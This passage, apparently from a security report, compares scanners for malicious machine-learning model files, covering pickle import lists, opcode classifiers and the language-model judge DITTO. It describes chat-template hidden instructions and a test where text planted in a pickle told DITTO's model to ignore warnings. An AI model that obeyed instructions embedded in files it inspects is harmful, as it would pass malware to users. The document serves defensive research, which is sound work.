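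Researchers had already demonstrated hidden instructions in chat templates, but Düzgün found no earlier public report of a file that combined them with a trojan. Scanning the Mir2k files on the day of upload would have found a harmless template, and the result would have been out of date within days.

Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by November 29, according to KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026), a German news report. But an exact copy of one malicious file was still available that day from Ollama's model library, where it had 173 downloads. Removing a model from one hub doesn't remove it from others, or from the computers of people who already have it.

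Hugging Face's antivirus scan may never have examined the trojans. Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning* says that ClamAV checks every file after each change, but KIberblick, citing Hugging Face's documentation, reports that the check covers only files under 2 gigabytes. Judging by its name, one of the Mir2k models has nine billion weights, which would exceed 2 gigabytes even at two bits each. If the limit applies, ClamAV would have skipped that file. A scan might have missed the other trojan, because its compression removed the patterns that signatures match.

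Hugging Face also warns that a file with no badge may still be waiting for its scan, or the scan may have failed, though users could easily mistake the missing badge for a clean result.

Safetensors and GGUF files are much safer than pickles, which can run code when loaded. Users still need to check whether the model requires remote code, what its chat template adds to the conversation, and whether its instructions include running a script. A pickle scanner checks none of these, so a clean result is very little evidence that a repository with no pickle files is safe.

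## Checking a pickle file against lists of imports

Ordinary antivirus signatures raise few false alarms on model files but miss many malicious ones, much as they do with programs. Ohayon and colleagues ran ClamAV 1.5.1 on pickle files they collected from Hugging Face. It flagged 3 of the 79 malicious files (3.8%) and 1 of the 648 harmless ones (0.15%). On a second collection, from Kellas and colleagues, it flagged about 27% of the malicious files and just under 1% of the harmless ones.

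A malicious pickle contains little for a signature to match. It can be a few dozen bytes long and consist mostly of the name of an ordinary Python function and the text to pass to it. A signature for the whole sequence stops matching when the attacker changes the text, and a signature for the function name alone also matches harmless models.

Hugging Face's guide to pickle scanning, which is several years old, says that ClamAV "doesn't cover pickle exploits". A newer post by Cisco, which makes ClamAV, says that it can now detect dangerous pickles in common model formats, using new signatures that also work in older versions of the engine. Ohayon and colleagues tested a version recent enough to have this support, and it still missed 76 of 79 files. But the result depends on which signatures they had installed, and the paper gives only the engine's version, so the test doesn't settle whether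 ClamAV can now detect dangerous pickles. The paper also describes one malicious file as flagged by ClamAV, then reports that ClamAV detected none of the five files in the set containing it. Two copies of ClamAV with different signatures would explain this.

VirusTotal had a recall of 7.7% in the same test, but this is weak evidence of how well its antivirus engines detect malicious models. Ohayon and colleagues computed each file's hash and checked whether any engine had ever flagged a file with that hash, without uploading the files themselves. A model that nobody had sent to VirusTotal had no record, so it counted as harmless.

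### How an import scanner works

Scanners made for pickle look at which functions and classes a file imports. They work in four steps:

1. Find the pickle. In a typical PyTorch model it is one small entry in a ZIP archive.
2. Read the opcodes in order without executing them, for example with Python's *pickletools* module.
3. Collect the imports. The older GLOBAL opcode carries the name of the function with it. A newer one, STACK_GLOBAL, takes the name from the stack, so the scanner has to keep track of the text that earlier opcodes put there.
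4. Compare each name with a list.

The scanner can skip the weights, so it is fast even on large models. In the test by Ohayon and colleagues, PickleScan, the import scanner that Hugging Face uses, averaged 0.17 seconds per file, and ClamAV averaged almost 12.

PickleScan's PyPI page, *Security scanner detecting Python Pickle files performing suspicious actions*, shows a typical result. The tool opens a demonstration model, finds the pickle inside the archive and reports that it imports `eval`, a built-in function that runs text as Python code. The summary counts one "infected" file. That term comes from antivirus software and overstates the result, because the scan has established only that the file imports a function on a list. PickleScan returns different exit codes for a clean scan, a detection and a failed scan, so a script that checks only for detections will let through files whose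 scans failed.

Import scanners differ mainly in what they do about a name they don't know:

| The file imports | Denylist | Allowlist | Both lists |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A function known to be dangerous | Alarm | Alarm | Alarm |
| A function known to be harmless | No alarm | No alarm | No alarm |
| A function on no list | No alarm | Alarm | Warning |

ModelScan, an open-source tool from the security company Protect AI, mainly uses a denylist. It also scans formats other than pickle, including those of TensorFlow and Keras. McRee (2025), in *ModelScan*, tested it on a small PyTorch model that classifies text as positive or negative, and it found no issues. McRee then added an instruction to the model file that read McRee's own cloud credentials when the model loaded, and ModelScan rated the new file "Critical". This was an easy case to detect because the function that ran the instruction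 was already on the denylist.

Fickling, from the security company Trail of Bits, uses an allowlist. It also translates the pickle into ordinary Python code without running it, so an analyst can read what the file would do. Its safety report can include warning signs other than imports, such as a function call whose result the file never uses, which a harmless model would rarely need.

PickleScan uses both kinds of list.

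### Fickling's move to an allowlist

Trail of Bits redesigned part of Fickling in 2025 because it considered denylists unworkable. A complete denylist would have to include every dangerous function in virtually every Python library. To show the problem, the company uploaded a malicious pickle to a test repository on Hugging Face. The file could replace the model with another from the internet. According to Trail of Bits' *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner*, none of Hugging Face's scanners flagged it.

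The new scanner permits only imports that meet four conditions. An import must not:

- run code or lead to code running, in any form
- read or change the attributes or items of an object
- import other Python objects, or get hold of ones already in memory
- start another round of deserialization, even indirectly

These conditions would exclude much ordinary Python, but most popular models need the same few imports. Trail of Bits examined 3,000 pickle files from the most downloaded repositories on Hugging Face and put the innocuous imports on the list of allowed imports. On the company's own benchmark, Fickling caught all the malicious files and passed 99% of the clean ones.

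The perfect recall applies only to payloads that Trail of Bits staff chose, because they made the malicious files by inserting those payloads into clean ones. The 99% figure is for files from public Hugging Face repositories, which were also the source of the list. It could be much lower for models from a less popular library.

Users can add imports to the list for a model that needs them. PyPI's *Fickling*, the tool's current manual, warns them to check first that an added import can't let an attacker run code, and offers a review by the developers to anyone who is unsure. Most people who just want to load a model probably have no other realistic way to check whether an import is safe.

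### What Hugging Face runs, and what its labels mean

Hugging Face shows results from several scanners next to each file:

| Scanner | What it does |
| --- | --- |
| ClamAV | Checks files against malware signatures |
| PickleScan | Lists the imports in pickle files and highlights suspicious ones |
| Protect AI's Guardian | Looks for attacks in pickle, Keras and other formats |
| JFrog's scanner | Analyses any code it finds in a model for malicious use |
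| VirusTotal | Supplies its analysis results for the file |

Guardian and ModelScan are separate Protect AI products. Guardian benefits from reports by security researchers who are rewarded for finding flaws, according to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* page on Protect AI. By April 1, 2025, Guardian had scanned 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million repositories (Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned*).

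JFrog designed its scanner to reduce false alarms. Hugging Face's page on JFrog, also titled *Third-party scanner*, explains that code inside a model file is not always malicious, so the scanner examines the code before raising an alarm. JFrog says this eliminates 96% of the false positives from the hub's other scanners. That figure means little without the scanner's recall, because a scanner that never raised an alarm would eliminate all false positives.

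The hub added VirusTotal results in October 2025. It looks up files by their hash, xcid and bquintero write in *Hugging Face and VirusTotal collaborate to strengthen AI security*. This has the same weakness as the hash test by Ohayon and colleagues, because a newly made malicious model will usually have no record. VirusTotal (2025) announced that it was adding support for PickleScan and ModelScan to its service. If VirusTotal runs the same tool as the hub, a second clean result adds almost nothing to the first.

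If a scan marks any file as unsafe, Hugging Face puts a warning on the whole repository. Its test repository, *unsafe-model*, has the message "This model has 1 file scanned as unsafe" at the top of the page. Next to the 751-byte file, the page lists one detected import, `exec`, another built-in function that runs text as code.

The pickle labels are "safe", "caution" and "unsafe". "Unsafe" means that the file imports something on the list of dangerous functions. "Safe" means only that every import the scanner found is on the list of harmless ones. "Caution" probably means that an import is on neither list, which would explain why this label is so much more common than "unsafe".

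Hugging Face's guide says the scan "is not 100% foolproof" and that users are responsible for checking whether a file is safe. It also says that Hugging Face maintains the lists of imports on a best-effort basis and doesn't audit Python packages.

### Why ordinary YOLO models set off alarms

Qin and colleagues inspected all 21 of the popular files that Hugging Face had labelled "unsafe" and found nothing malicious. ModelScan, PickleScan and Fickling flagged all 21. The most popular file has about 600,000 downloads a month.

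Most of the 21 are YOLO models that users had trained further on their own data. YOLO is a family of models that find objects in images, and the company Ultralytics publishes the software for them. When Python loads such a file, it has to rebuild Detect, the module that does the detecting. To get that module's `forward` method, which processes an image, the pickle imports `getattr`, Python's function for fetching attributes, and calls it with the Detect module and the text "forward". The call returns part of the model that the user wanted to load anyway.

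But `getattr` will fetch any attribute of any object it receives. An attacker can use it to reach a dangerous function that the file never imports by name, so a scanner that ignored `getattr` would leave a large gap. An import scanner finds the same name in a harmless file and a malicious one. The files differ in the two values passed to `getattr` and in what they do with the result. PickleScan and ModelScan report neither, so their alarm for a YOLO model shows only that the file imports `getattr`, which they classify as dangerous.

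This also happens with models other than YOLO. Another harmless model in the same study uses `getattr` to look up training settings, such as whether to evaluate the model every so many steps. A weather model from ECMWF, Europe's weather-forecasting centre, triggers alarms from all three tools because it sets up standard layers with `functools.partial`, which fills in some of another function's inputs in advance.

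Fickling's newer allowlist can't solve this problem either. Its second condition excludes anything that reads an object's attributes, which `getattr` does. A user could add `getattr` to the list to load a YOLO model, but the list would then also allow `getattr` in a malicious model.

All 21 alarms were false, but an "unsafe" label may be right for other models. Qin and colleagues looked only at popular repositories, and a malicious model may well disappear before it becomes popular. The label deserves more weight on an obscure model from an unknown account.

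### Results on PickleBench

Qin and colleagues tested the three tools on PickleBench, a benchmark they built from 959 harmless and 92 malicious pickle-based models:

| | ModelScan | PickleScan | Fickling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scanning coverage | 79.3% | 98.3% | 98.9% |
| False-positive rate | 4.9% | 28.7% | 99.5% |
| Malicious files passed as safe | 8.4% | 0% | 1.2% |
| F1 | 0.776 | 0.382 | 0.147 |
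| Average time per file | 0.16 s | 0.21 s | 0.25 s |

The scanners' false-positive rates follow from their lists. ModelScan flags only names listed as dangerous, so it flagged about one harmless file in 20. PickleScan also reports names that aren't on its lists, and it flagged more than one in four. Fickling flagged nearly every file, and its F1 score is slightly below the 0.16 that a scanner would get by flagging every file in the benchmark.

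All the rates in the table except coverage leave out files on which a tool failed. The published figures imply that ModelScan failed on 9 of the 92 malicious files, PickleScan on 8 and Fickling on 9. PickleScan's 0% therefore means that it flagged all 84 malicious files it could read. Someone who treated failed scans as clean would have opened the other eight.

The harmless files aren't a random sample of what people download, which affects ModelScan's results in particular. Hugging Face had no valid scan result for 685 of the 959 files, and these may include more unusual files than most collections. All 209 harmless files that ModelScan failed to scan were in this group. Another 21 are the "unsafe" files described above, which are in the benchmark because a scanner had already flagged them. All 21 are among ModelScan's roughly 37 false alarms, and without them its false-positive rate would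 be about 2%.

Ohayon and colleagues got a different result for ModelScan, which flagged every harmless file in their own collection and in the one from Kellas and colleagues. Nearly all the harmless files in the Kellas collection are also in PickleBench, where ModelScan flagged only about 16 of them. The files can't explain such a difference, so the two teams must have used different versions or settings, or interpreted the output differently. Ohayon and colleagues counted a file as flagged if ModelScan reported any issue, while Qin and colleagues say they followed each tool's documentation. Neither paper resolves the conflict, so it is safer to run ModelScan on a few known harmless models than to rely on either figure.

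The results for Fickling vary even more. It flagged 1% of clean files in Trail of Bits' own benchmark, 14% and 43% in the two collections that Ohayon and colleagues used, and 99.5% in PickleBench. This is partly because Fickling contains two checks. The 1% result is for the check with the machine-learning allowlist, which users have to switch on and which then inspects imports as a model loads. The other check is a general safety check for any pickle. Qin and colleagues write that Fickling permits only a few built-in types such as `set` and `bool`, which doesn't match the machine-learning allowlist, so they probably tested the general check. A list that omits PyTorch's own functions for rebuilding weights will reject nearly every PyTorch model.

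(The general check was also meant to include a test against a machine-learning allowlist. In versions up to 0.1.11, a programming error made Fickling skip that test for every import, according to OSV's *PYSEC 2026 2150*. Skipping a test can't cause false alarms, so the error doesn't explain the 99.5%, but it may have let some malicious files through.)

### How import scanners miss attacks

Import scanners fail in two main ways. The first is that a dangerous function isn't on the list. In December 2025, for example, GitLab's *GHSA-hgrh-qx5j-jfwx* (2025) reported that PickleScan's list of unsafe imports lacked a function from Python's standard library that could let an attacker run code. Python comes with many functions, other packages add more, and the maintainers of a denylist have to think of each dangerous one before an attacker does.

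Fickling has had the same problem because its general check also uses a denylist. In February 2026, a researcher reported that this check rated files as likely safe even though they called dangerous standard library functions. The researcher attributed this to a particular combination of opcodes. Fickling's maintainers replied that their analysis worked as intended and that the opcodes were not the cause, and they added the missing modules to the denylist (GCVE's *Fickling has safety check bypass via REDUCE+BUILD opcode sequence* (2026)).

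The second kind of failure occurs when the scanner reads a file differently from the program that loads it. A scanner has its own code for opening archives and finding the pickle inside. If the loader accepts a kind of packaging that the scanner doesn't, the scanner may stop with an error, or examine the wrong part of the file and report nothing. The two broken models that ReversingLabs found in 2025 got past PickleScan this way.

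PickleBench includes seven malicious files packaged in ways that a common loader can open, but none of the three scanners could finish scanning any of them. The scanners never reached the imports, so no list would have helped. Ohayon and colleagues also describe a real upload, a malicious file from Hugging Face whose import list looked like that of an ordinary model made with scikit-learn, a popular machine-learning library. Loading it with the usual tool for such models ran a system command.

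A scanner can also finish without errors and still misread the file. Qin and colleagues made two test files using a new kind of attack, which refers to a dangerous function indirectly so that its name never appears as a normal import. ModelScan reported no problem with either file, and Fickling crashed on both because of a bug. PickleScan didn't identify the function the files would call. It flagged them only because they contained another import it didn't recognise, and flagging unrecognised imports also causes many of its false alarms.

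An allowlist largely solves the first problem, because the scanner flags any function missing from the list. It doesn't help with the second while the scanner still has to find the pickle itself. Fickling's machine-learning check avoids part of this difficulty by running inside Python's own pickle loader, where it can check each import just before the loader makes it.

### How the maintainers respond

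PickleScan's maintainers mostly deal with a missed attack by extending its denylist. Under their instructions on GitHub, a contributor first makes a sample file that reproduces the problem and adds a test to show that the scanner misses it. The contributor then updates the denylist and checks that the test passes.

Version 0.0.22 of PickleScan fixed both kinds of failure. It added missing functions to the list and made the scanner check pickles in PyTorch models that had unusual file extensions, which it had skipped (Safety CLI). Qin and colleagues reported their two indirect attacks to the affected projects before publishing them.

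These repairs help only people who install them. Anyone who scans files on their own computer should update the scanner about as often as antivirus signatures. A scan result from last year reflects last year's list, even if the model file hasn't changed since.

### Capabilities instead of known attacks

PickleScan's lists are maintained much like an antivirus database, but their entries differ. An antivirus signature comes from malware that somebody has seen, whereas a function can be put on an import denylist just because it could do harm. It may never have been used in an attack, and it may be common in legitimate code.

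The precision of such an entry depends on how often harmless models need the function. Few models have a good reason to import `exec`, so an alarm for it is worth taking seriously. An alarm for `getattr` on a YOLO model is only weak evidence that the file is malicious. The broad YARA rules described earlier had the same problem when they matched any program that used a common Windows function.

An import list can catch a new attack if the attack uses a listed function, which signatures rarely manage. PickleScan caught every malicious file it could read in PickleBench, but it flagged about 272 harmless files alongside the 84 malicious ones, so fewer than one alarm in four was right. People would normally expect these results from a learned classifier with a very low threshold. Removing `getattr` and similar names from the list would cut the false alarms but let some attacks through. To avoid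 that trade-off, a scanner has to consider more than the names of the imports.

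## Judging a pickle file with a trained classifier or a language model

A pickle program contains evidence beyond its list of imports, and three research scanners use it in different ways. SafePickle, published in February 2026, counts how often each opcode occurs and gives the counts to a trained classifier. MalHug, which found 91 malicious models in 2024, extracts the code a file would run and checks it with rules. DITTO, published in October 2026, simulates loading the file and has a language model judge the result.

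### Counting opcodes

SafePickle uses no list of imports. Ohayon and colleagues read each pickle with Python's *pickletools* module, without running it, and calculate every opcode's share of the program:

f_i = count of opcode i / count of all opcodes

The shares add up to 1, so long and short programs end up on the same scale. The pair (1, 2) from the first section has six opcodes. Saved in the same version of the format, `range(15)` has eleven, partly because Python also stores the range's start and step:

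| Opcode | What it does | Share in (1, 2) | Share in range(15) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PROTO | gives the version of the format | 1/6 = 16.7% | 1/11 = 9.1% |
| BININT1 | pushes a small number | 2/6 = 33.3% | 3/11 = 27.3% |
| TUPLE2 | makes a pair | 1/6 = 16.7% | 0% |
| TUPLE3 | makes a group of three | 0% | 1/11 = 9.1% |
| BINPUT | copies an object into the memo | 1/6 = 16.7% | 3/11 = 27.3% |
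| GLOBAL | imports a named function or class | 0% | 1/11 = 9.1% |
| REDUCE | calls it | 0% | 1/11 = 9.1% |
| STOP | ends the program | 1/6 = 16.7% | 1/11 = 9.1% |

The right-hand column shows that the file imports something and calls it, but not what it calls or with which values. Python's `slice(0, 15, 1)` is a different kind of object but has exactly the same shares, since only the name in the file differs. That name could also belong to a dangerous function. The shares leave out the order of the opcodes, so they can't show whether the result of a call becomes part of the model or goes unused.

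The method can still work if malicious files have an unusual mix of opcodes. The pickle in an ordinary PyTorch model rebuilds many tensors, using much the same opcodes each time, so a file that consists mainly of one function call looks quite different. But this difference depends on how attackers have built their files so far, and a harmful call inside a full-sized model changes the opcode shares very little. Ohayon and colleagues leave it to future work to test the classifier on files with deliberately altered opcode shares.

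### SafePickle on familiar and unfamiliar files

Ohayon and colleagues labeled their 727 files by translating each pickle into equivalent Python code, without running it, and looking for operations that loading a model doesn't need. They then trained three classifiers on both harmless and malicious files: a random forest, boosted trees, and a neural network. A random forest is a set of decision trees that learn from different random samples of the data and vote on each file.

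They also trained three anomaly detectors on harmless files alone. An anomaly detector flags any file that differs too much from the ones it has seen, so it doesn't need malicious examples, which are scarce. On files held back from training, the results were:

| Detector | Trained on | Recall | Harmless files passed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random forest | Both classes | 87.5% | 96.9% |
| Boosted trees | Both classes | 87.5% | 93.1% |
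| Neural network | Both classes | 81.3% | 94.6% |
| Local outlier factor | Harmless files | 87.5% | 90.8% |
| Isolation forest | Harmless files | 89.5% | 87.7% |
| One-class SVM | Harmless files | 87.5% | 86.2% |

Nearly all these percentages fit a test set of 16 malicious and 130 harmless files. The random forest would then have missed two malicious files and flagged four harmless ones. With only 16 malicious files, its true recall could be anywhere from about 62% to 98%, so the small differences in recall mean nothing. (The paper's F1 of 90% for the random forest averages both classes, and the figure for malicious files alone is about 82%.)

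The random forest did much worse on the collection from Kellas and colleagues, which it had not seen in training. It caught 93% of the malicious files but passed only 60.8% of the 255 harmless ones, wrongly flagging about 100. The boosted trees did almost the same. The neural network passed 87.8% of the harmless files but caught only 57.9% of the malicious ones.

Opcode shares do help separate harmful from harmless files in this second collection. When Ohayon and colleagues trained a new random forest on part of it and tested on the rest, 96% of harmless files passed and recall was 86%. But the boundary learned from one collection didn't fit the other. Different libraries save their models with different mixes of opcodes, so a harmless model from an unfamiliar library can look abnormal. Anyone using such a classifier would need to train it, and check its false alarms, on harmless files from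 the libraries they actually use.

SafePickle also flagged nine malicious files in unusual packaging that existing scanners had failed to open, and five real malicious uploads. These results are limited evidence that it can tell malicious files from harmless ones, because neither test included harmless files and the classifier readily flags unfamiliar files. The packaging result is also due more to finding the pickle than to the classifier, since the packaging has no effect on the opcode shares once the scanner has unpacked the file.

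The paper reports average times per file, including opcode extraction, of 0.9 milliseconds for the random forest and 0.016 milliseconds for the boosted trees. Python would need far longer than 0.016 milliseconds to read a pickle with thousands of opcodes, so the figures probably cover only the scoring. Ohayon and colleagues have published their dataset but not their code, which is proprietary.

In *Malicious ML Model Detection by Learning Dynamic Behaviors*, Nambiar, Pradhan and Soremekun (2026) trained a one-class SVM on the opcodes of popular text-generation models. It flagged all 2,025 malicious test files and all 2,025 harmless ones. They conclude that static analysis lacks the necessary information, but SafePickle's detector of the same type passed 86% of harmless files. The settings that Nambiar and colleagues tried should have made their detector accept at least half of its own training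 files. Because it rejected every new file of the same kind, it was probably fitted too closely to the training files or set up incorrectly.

### Following the data with rules

MalHug, by Zhao and colleagues, examines the functions a pickle calls and their arguments, which opcode shares leave out. It first lists the pickle's opcodes and checks for ones that can import or call something. If any are present, Fickling translates the pickle into a syntax tree, which represents the equivalent Python code as a structure that software can search. MalHug then extracts suspicious code from the arguments of function calls, since a malicious pickle often passes a whole script to Python as text.

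The next step is taint analysis, which follows data through that code from a "source" to a "sink". A function that reads information about the computer is a source, and one that sends data over the network is a sink. Many harmless programs contain both, but if information from the source reaches the sink, the code may be stealing it. Zhao and colleagues wrote source and sink pairs for several kinds of attack. They also added YARA rules for signs that Python function names don't reveal, such as suspicious system commands and disguised code.

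Checking the arguments passed to `getattr` prevents many false alarms. Zhao and colleagues found 3,775 uses of it in models on Hugging Face, examined the values passed to it, and found no attacks. A scanner that flagged `getattr` by name alone would have raised a false alarm for every one of these uses.

But people have to write MalHug's pairs and patterns, so it finds only the kinds of behaviour that somebody has thought to describe. Its error rates are also unknown. Zhao and colleagues had no labelled collection to test it on, so they ran it on the hub and reviewed its findings by hand. Some of the code it flagged turned out to be researchers' harmless demonstrations. (Ohayon and colleagues describe MalHug as based on a language model, but it doesn't use one.)

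### How DITTO simulates a load

DITTO also examines how a file uses its imports, but replaces the handwritten rules with a language model. Qin and colleagues divide the work into four steps:

1. **Open the file with the real loader.** DITTO starts the function the user would use, such as PyTorch's own loader, and lets it unpack the file. When the loader is about to hand a pickle to Python, DITTO takes the pickle instead. It therefore examines the same pickle that the user's computer would run, which avoids the mismatches that defeated the import scanners.
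2. **Simulate the pickle program.** DITTO carries out the opcodes that only build data. It doesn't perform imports, function calls or changes to outside objects unless they involve only names on PyTorch's list of safe imports. For the others, it puts a placeholder on the stack and records what the step would have done.
3. **Discard the routine steps.** Starting from each sensitive step, DITTO works backwards through everything that step depends on. It keeps those steps and drops the rest.
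4. **Get a verdict.** A language model reads the remaining steps and decides whether they fit the rebuilding of a model.

The harmless YOLO models described earlier show how placeholders work. In simplified form:

| Step in the pickle | What Python would do | What DITTO records |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Import `getattr` | Fetch the function | A = the function `getattr` |
| Build the Detect module | Create the object | B = a Detect module |
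| Call `getattr` with the module and "forward" | Return the module's `forward` method | C = the result of calling A with B and "forward" |

An import scanner reports only the first row. DITTO's language model receives all three, so it can recognize that the file is fetching an ordinary part of an image model. If C were later used in another call, the record would include that too.

When a name is missing from PyTorch's list, DITTO has the language model examine how the file uses that name, rather than raising an alarm as an ordinary allowlist scanner would. DITTO therefore ignores any attack made entirely from listed functions. Qin and colleagues know of attacks on other systems that combine supposedly safe functions, but they know of none that works with PyTorch's list.

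In the third step, DITTO cut the average file's record from 2,995 steps to 404, which reduced the text for the language model from about 255,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 28,000. The longest record fell from 11 million tokens, far too many for the model to read at once, to about 196,000.

DITTO instructs the language model to treat any function call as malicious unless its purpose is to load a model's structure or weights. For each import outside the list, the language model describes how the file uses it and labels the purpose benign, malicious or uncertain. It then gives its reasons and a verdict on the whole file, either "likely benign" or "likely malicious". By default, DITTO uses DeepSeek-V4-Flash, whose weights are public.

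### DITTO's results

Qin and colleagues tested DITTO on PickleBench, their collection of 959 harmless and 92 malicious files. They ran the default version three times, and its false alarms in the table are an average. The other rows show what happened when they removed the filtering step or changed the language model:

| Version | Files it couldn't finish | Malicious files missed | Harmless files flagged | Average time |
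| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Default | 0 | 0 | 7 | 4.2 s |
| Default without filtering | 8 | 0 | 50 | 6.8 s |
| With GPT-4.1-nano | 0 | 24 | 3 | 1.5 s |
| With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.1 s |

DITTO's default version finished every file, missed no malicious ones and had a false-positive rate of 0.7%, for an F1 of 0.966. The best import scanner in the same test had an F1 of 0.776. DITTO took four seconds, about 20 times as long as the import scanners, and the language model accounted for 96% of that time. That is still short compared with the time it takes to download most models.

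These are very good results, but the test has weaknesses. Missing none of 92 files is compatible with a true miss rate of about 3%. Most of the malicious files came from Kellas and colleagues, who got all but two of theirs from the findings of two existing scanners, so that collection is unlikely to include attacks that no scanner had noticed. Of the 1,051 files, 715 come from the study of other scanners' failures that guided DITTO's design. A collection gathered after the design was finished would be a better test of how DITTO handles files its makers haven't seen.

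Filtering made the verdicts faster and more accurate. Without it, the language model also received thousands of routine steps and raised seven times as many false alarms.

Changing the language model had an even larger effect. With GPT-4.1-nano, DITTO missed about a quarter of the malicious files, while with Gemini it made no mistakes. Choosing Gemini for that reason alone would be risky, because a difference of seven false alarms among 959 files could shrink or disappear on another collection. The GPT result is stronger evidence that DITTO needs to be tested again whenever its language model is replaced, even if the rest of the software stays the same.

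### What DITTO gets wrong

The default version raised 20 false alarms over the three runs, and Qin and colleagues read the explanation for each one. In 13 cases, the record didn't contain enough information to show that the file was harmless. For example, one file rebuilt an ordinary array of numbers, but its description of the array was unusual and incomplete, and the language model flagged it because of that uncertainty. Such false alarms are sensible, since a person who can't work out what a file is doing probably shouldn't open it.

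In the other seven cases, the language model's verdict contradicted its own explanation. For example, it described a model from NVIDIA as performing standard reconstruction and found nothing malicious, but gave the verdict "likely malicious". Software could probably catch some of these contradictions by comparing the verdict with the labels for each import. Until such a check is added, a user who gets an alarm from DITTO should read the explanation before deleting the file.

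The 24 files that GPT-4.1-nano missed were mostly obvious demonstrations, such as files that run a command to print a message. Whether these are errors depends on what "malicious" means. Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, ran the 84 files that Kellas and colleagues had labelled malicious and found that 23 ran successfully and did nothing harmful, including 16 that only printed text. Another file contained no payload, and Qin and colleagues had independently moved it to the harmless group.

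Someone deciding whether to load a model has good reason to count the demonstrations as malicious. A file that runs an unrequested command to print a greeting has the same structure as one that runs a command to steal passwords, and nobody needs either command to get the weights. DITTO's instructions also treat demonstrations as malicious, so GPT-4.1-nano failed to follow its instructions.

### Text aimed at the language model

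A language model can also be influenced by the parts of a file it reads. The names and values in DITTO's record come from the pickle, so an attacker can put sentences there addressed to the model. Random forests don't have this weakness, because they receive only numbers.

Qin and colleagues tested once whether misleading text could stop DITTO's language model from flagging a malicious file. They placed a malicious call in the record of a harmless model with more than 800 sensitive steps, and added text claiming that the operations were routine and that the language model should ignore warnings. The language model still flagged the file and described the text as deceptive. One failed attempt against one model is weak evidence of resistance, and Qin and colleagues acknowledge that a more sophisticated attack might succeed.

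DITTO's record gives some protection because ordinary software produces it without the language model. Text in the file may change the verdict, but it can't remove a function call from the record. An analyst who distrusts the verdict can read the calls directly, which is much easier when few steps remain, as in one malicious file that went from 258 steps to two.

DITTO also has practical limits. It infers the loader from the file's extension unless the user names one, and the wrong loader can make its analysis incorrect. It also uses the real loader to unpack an untrusted file, so a bug in the loader could put the scanning computer at risk. If the language model runs on another company's servers, DITTO sends parts of the file there, which may rule it out for confidential models. Like other pickle scanners, it does not check the rest of the repository.

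### Is DITTO a learned classifier?

SafePickle is a learned classifier in the sense used so far. DITTO contains a trained model, but the model wasn't trained on labelled pickles, and its instructions include no examples. Qin and colleagues used labelled files only to test DITTO.

This difference matters most where examples are scarce. SafePickle had only 79 malicious files to learn from, and what it learned about harmless files didn't hold for a different collection. DITTO's language model was trained on a lot of Python code and documentation, so it can often recognise what a function from an unfamiliar library is for. It doesn't need retraining when a new library appears, although it has less relevant information to use if that library is obscure.

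A language model like DITTO's gives its user less control over errors than a learned classifier does. A learned classifier has a threshold that the user can move, but DITTO's model gives only one of two verdicts. The main way to change its balance between false alarms and misses is to change the model or the instructions and see what happens. A company that runs the model as an online service could also replace it with a new version and shift the balance without the user's knowledge.

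Asking a language model directly caught only 8.8% of the Windows malware in the test by Basciano and colleagues. Their model was of a different type, so the comparison isn't exact, but pickles are also much easier to judge. A pickle has no loops or conditions, so a simulation can list every step in order, and function names and many of their arguments appear as readable text. A harmless model file also has only one purpose, whereas a harmless Windows program might do almost anything, including much of what malware does.

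DITTO uses a list to select what to examine, as a signature scanner might, but relies on a model trained on code in general to judge it. It therefore fits neither side of the original division between signatures and learned classifiers.

### Learning from what a model does

Other researchers use dynamic analysis, loading the model in an isolated environment and judging what happens. Loading it on an ordinary computer would be unsafe. These studies also test trained classifiers and language models as the judge.

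Nambiar and colleagues built DynaHug, a scanner that records the system calls made while a model loads. System calls are a program's requests to the operating system, for example to open a file or start another program. A one-class SVM learns how often harmless models make each call. On text-generation models, DynaHug caught 2,011 of 2,025 malicious files and flagged one of 2,025 harmless ones. Nambiar and colleagues made all but 25 of the malicious files by inserting payloads into harmless models.

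DynaHug flagged all 336 files in the collection from Kellas and colleagues, although 252 were harmless. Ali and Case, who ran this test, explain that the detector was trained only on text-generation models and treated models for other tasks as abnormal. SafePickle also flagged harmless files in this collection because they differed from its training data.

Nambiar and colleagues also gave records of system calls to two language models, with a few examples. GPT-5.2 flagged 12 of the 2,025 harmless files and missed 221 of the malicious ones. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller and older model, missed only 15 malicious files but flagged 1,337 harmless ones. As with DITTO, the results depended heavily on the choice of language model. GPT-5.2 missed many more files than DITTO's default model did, perhaps partly because it is harder to infer a file's purpose from a list of system calls than from the names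 and values in a pickle. The two tests used different files, so this is only a guess.

ModelShield, which Ali and Case published in November 2026, gives a language model a smaller role. It runs each model and compares its system calls with 195 handwritten patterns of harmful behaviour, such as reading a private key and then sending data to an outside address. When no pattern matches, a language model can search the record for harmful behaviour that the patterns miss. People review its suggestions before adding any new pattern, so the language model helps write the rules but doesn't decide whether a file is harmful.

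On the Kellas collection, ModelShield flagged none of the 252 harmless files. ModelScan and PickleScan each flagged 16, which agrees with what Qin and colleagues found for ModelScan. But ModelShield caught only 47 of the 84 malicious files. Of the 37 it missed, 23 did nothing harmful, one had no payload, four had broken payloads, and nine needed Windows or software that was missing from the test computer. Installing the missing software raised the number caught to 52.

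DITTO looks for steps that have no place in loading a model, so it flagged every file from that collection that Qin and colleagues counted as malicious, including the demonstrations. ModelShield reports only harm it has observed. A hub that wants to remove real malware without annoying its users might prefer ModelShield. DITTO is the better choice for someone deciding whether to open a file, because a payload that does nothing on the test computer may still work on theirs.

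## Working out what a scanner's accuracy figures mean

Readers can check a published accuracy score with simple arithmetic if the paper also gives the rates used to calculate it. The five steps below do this for the pickle scanners already described. Figures called "recomputed" follow from the published rates but don't appear in the papers.

### 1. Ask which F1 the paper reports

An F1 score can be calculated for the malicious files, for the harmless files, or as the average of those two scores. Harmless files usually outnumber malicious ones and are easier to classify correctly, so the average tends to be higher than the score for malicious files alone.

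Ohayon and colleagues report an F1 of 90.0% for SafePickle's random forest. Its rates, as noted earlier, fit two misses among 16 malicious files and four false alarms among 130 harmless ones. The easiest way to compute F1 from counts is:

F1 = 2 × right alarms / (2 × right alarms + false alarms + misses)

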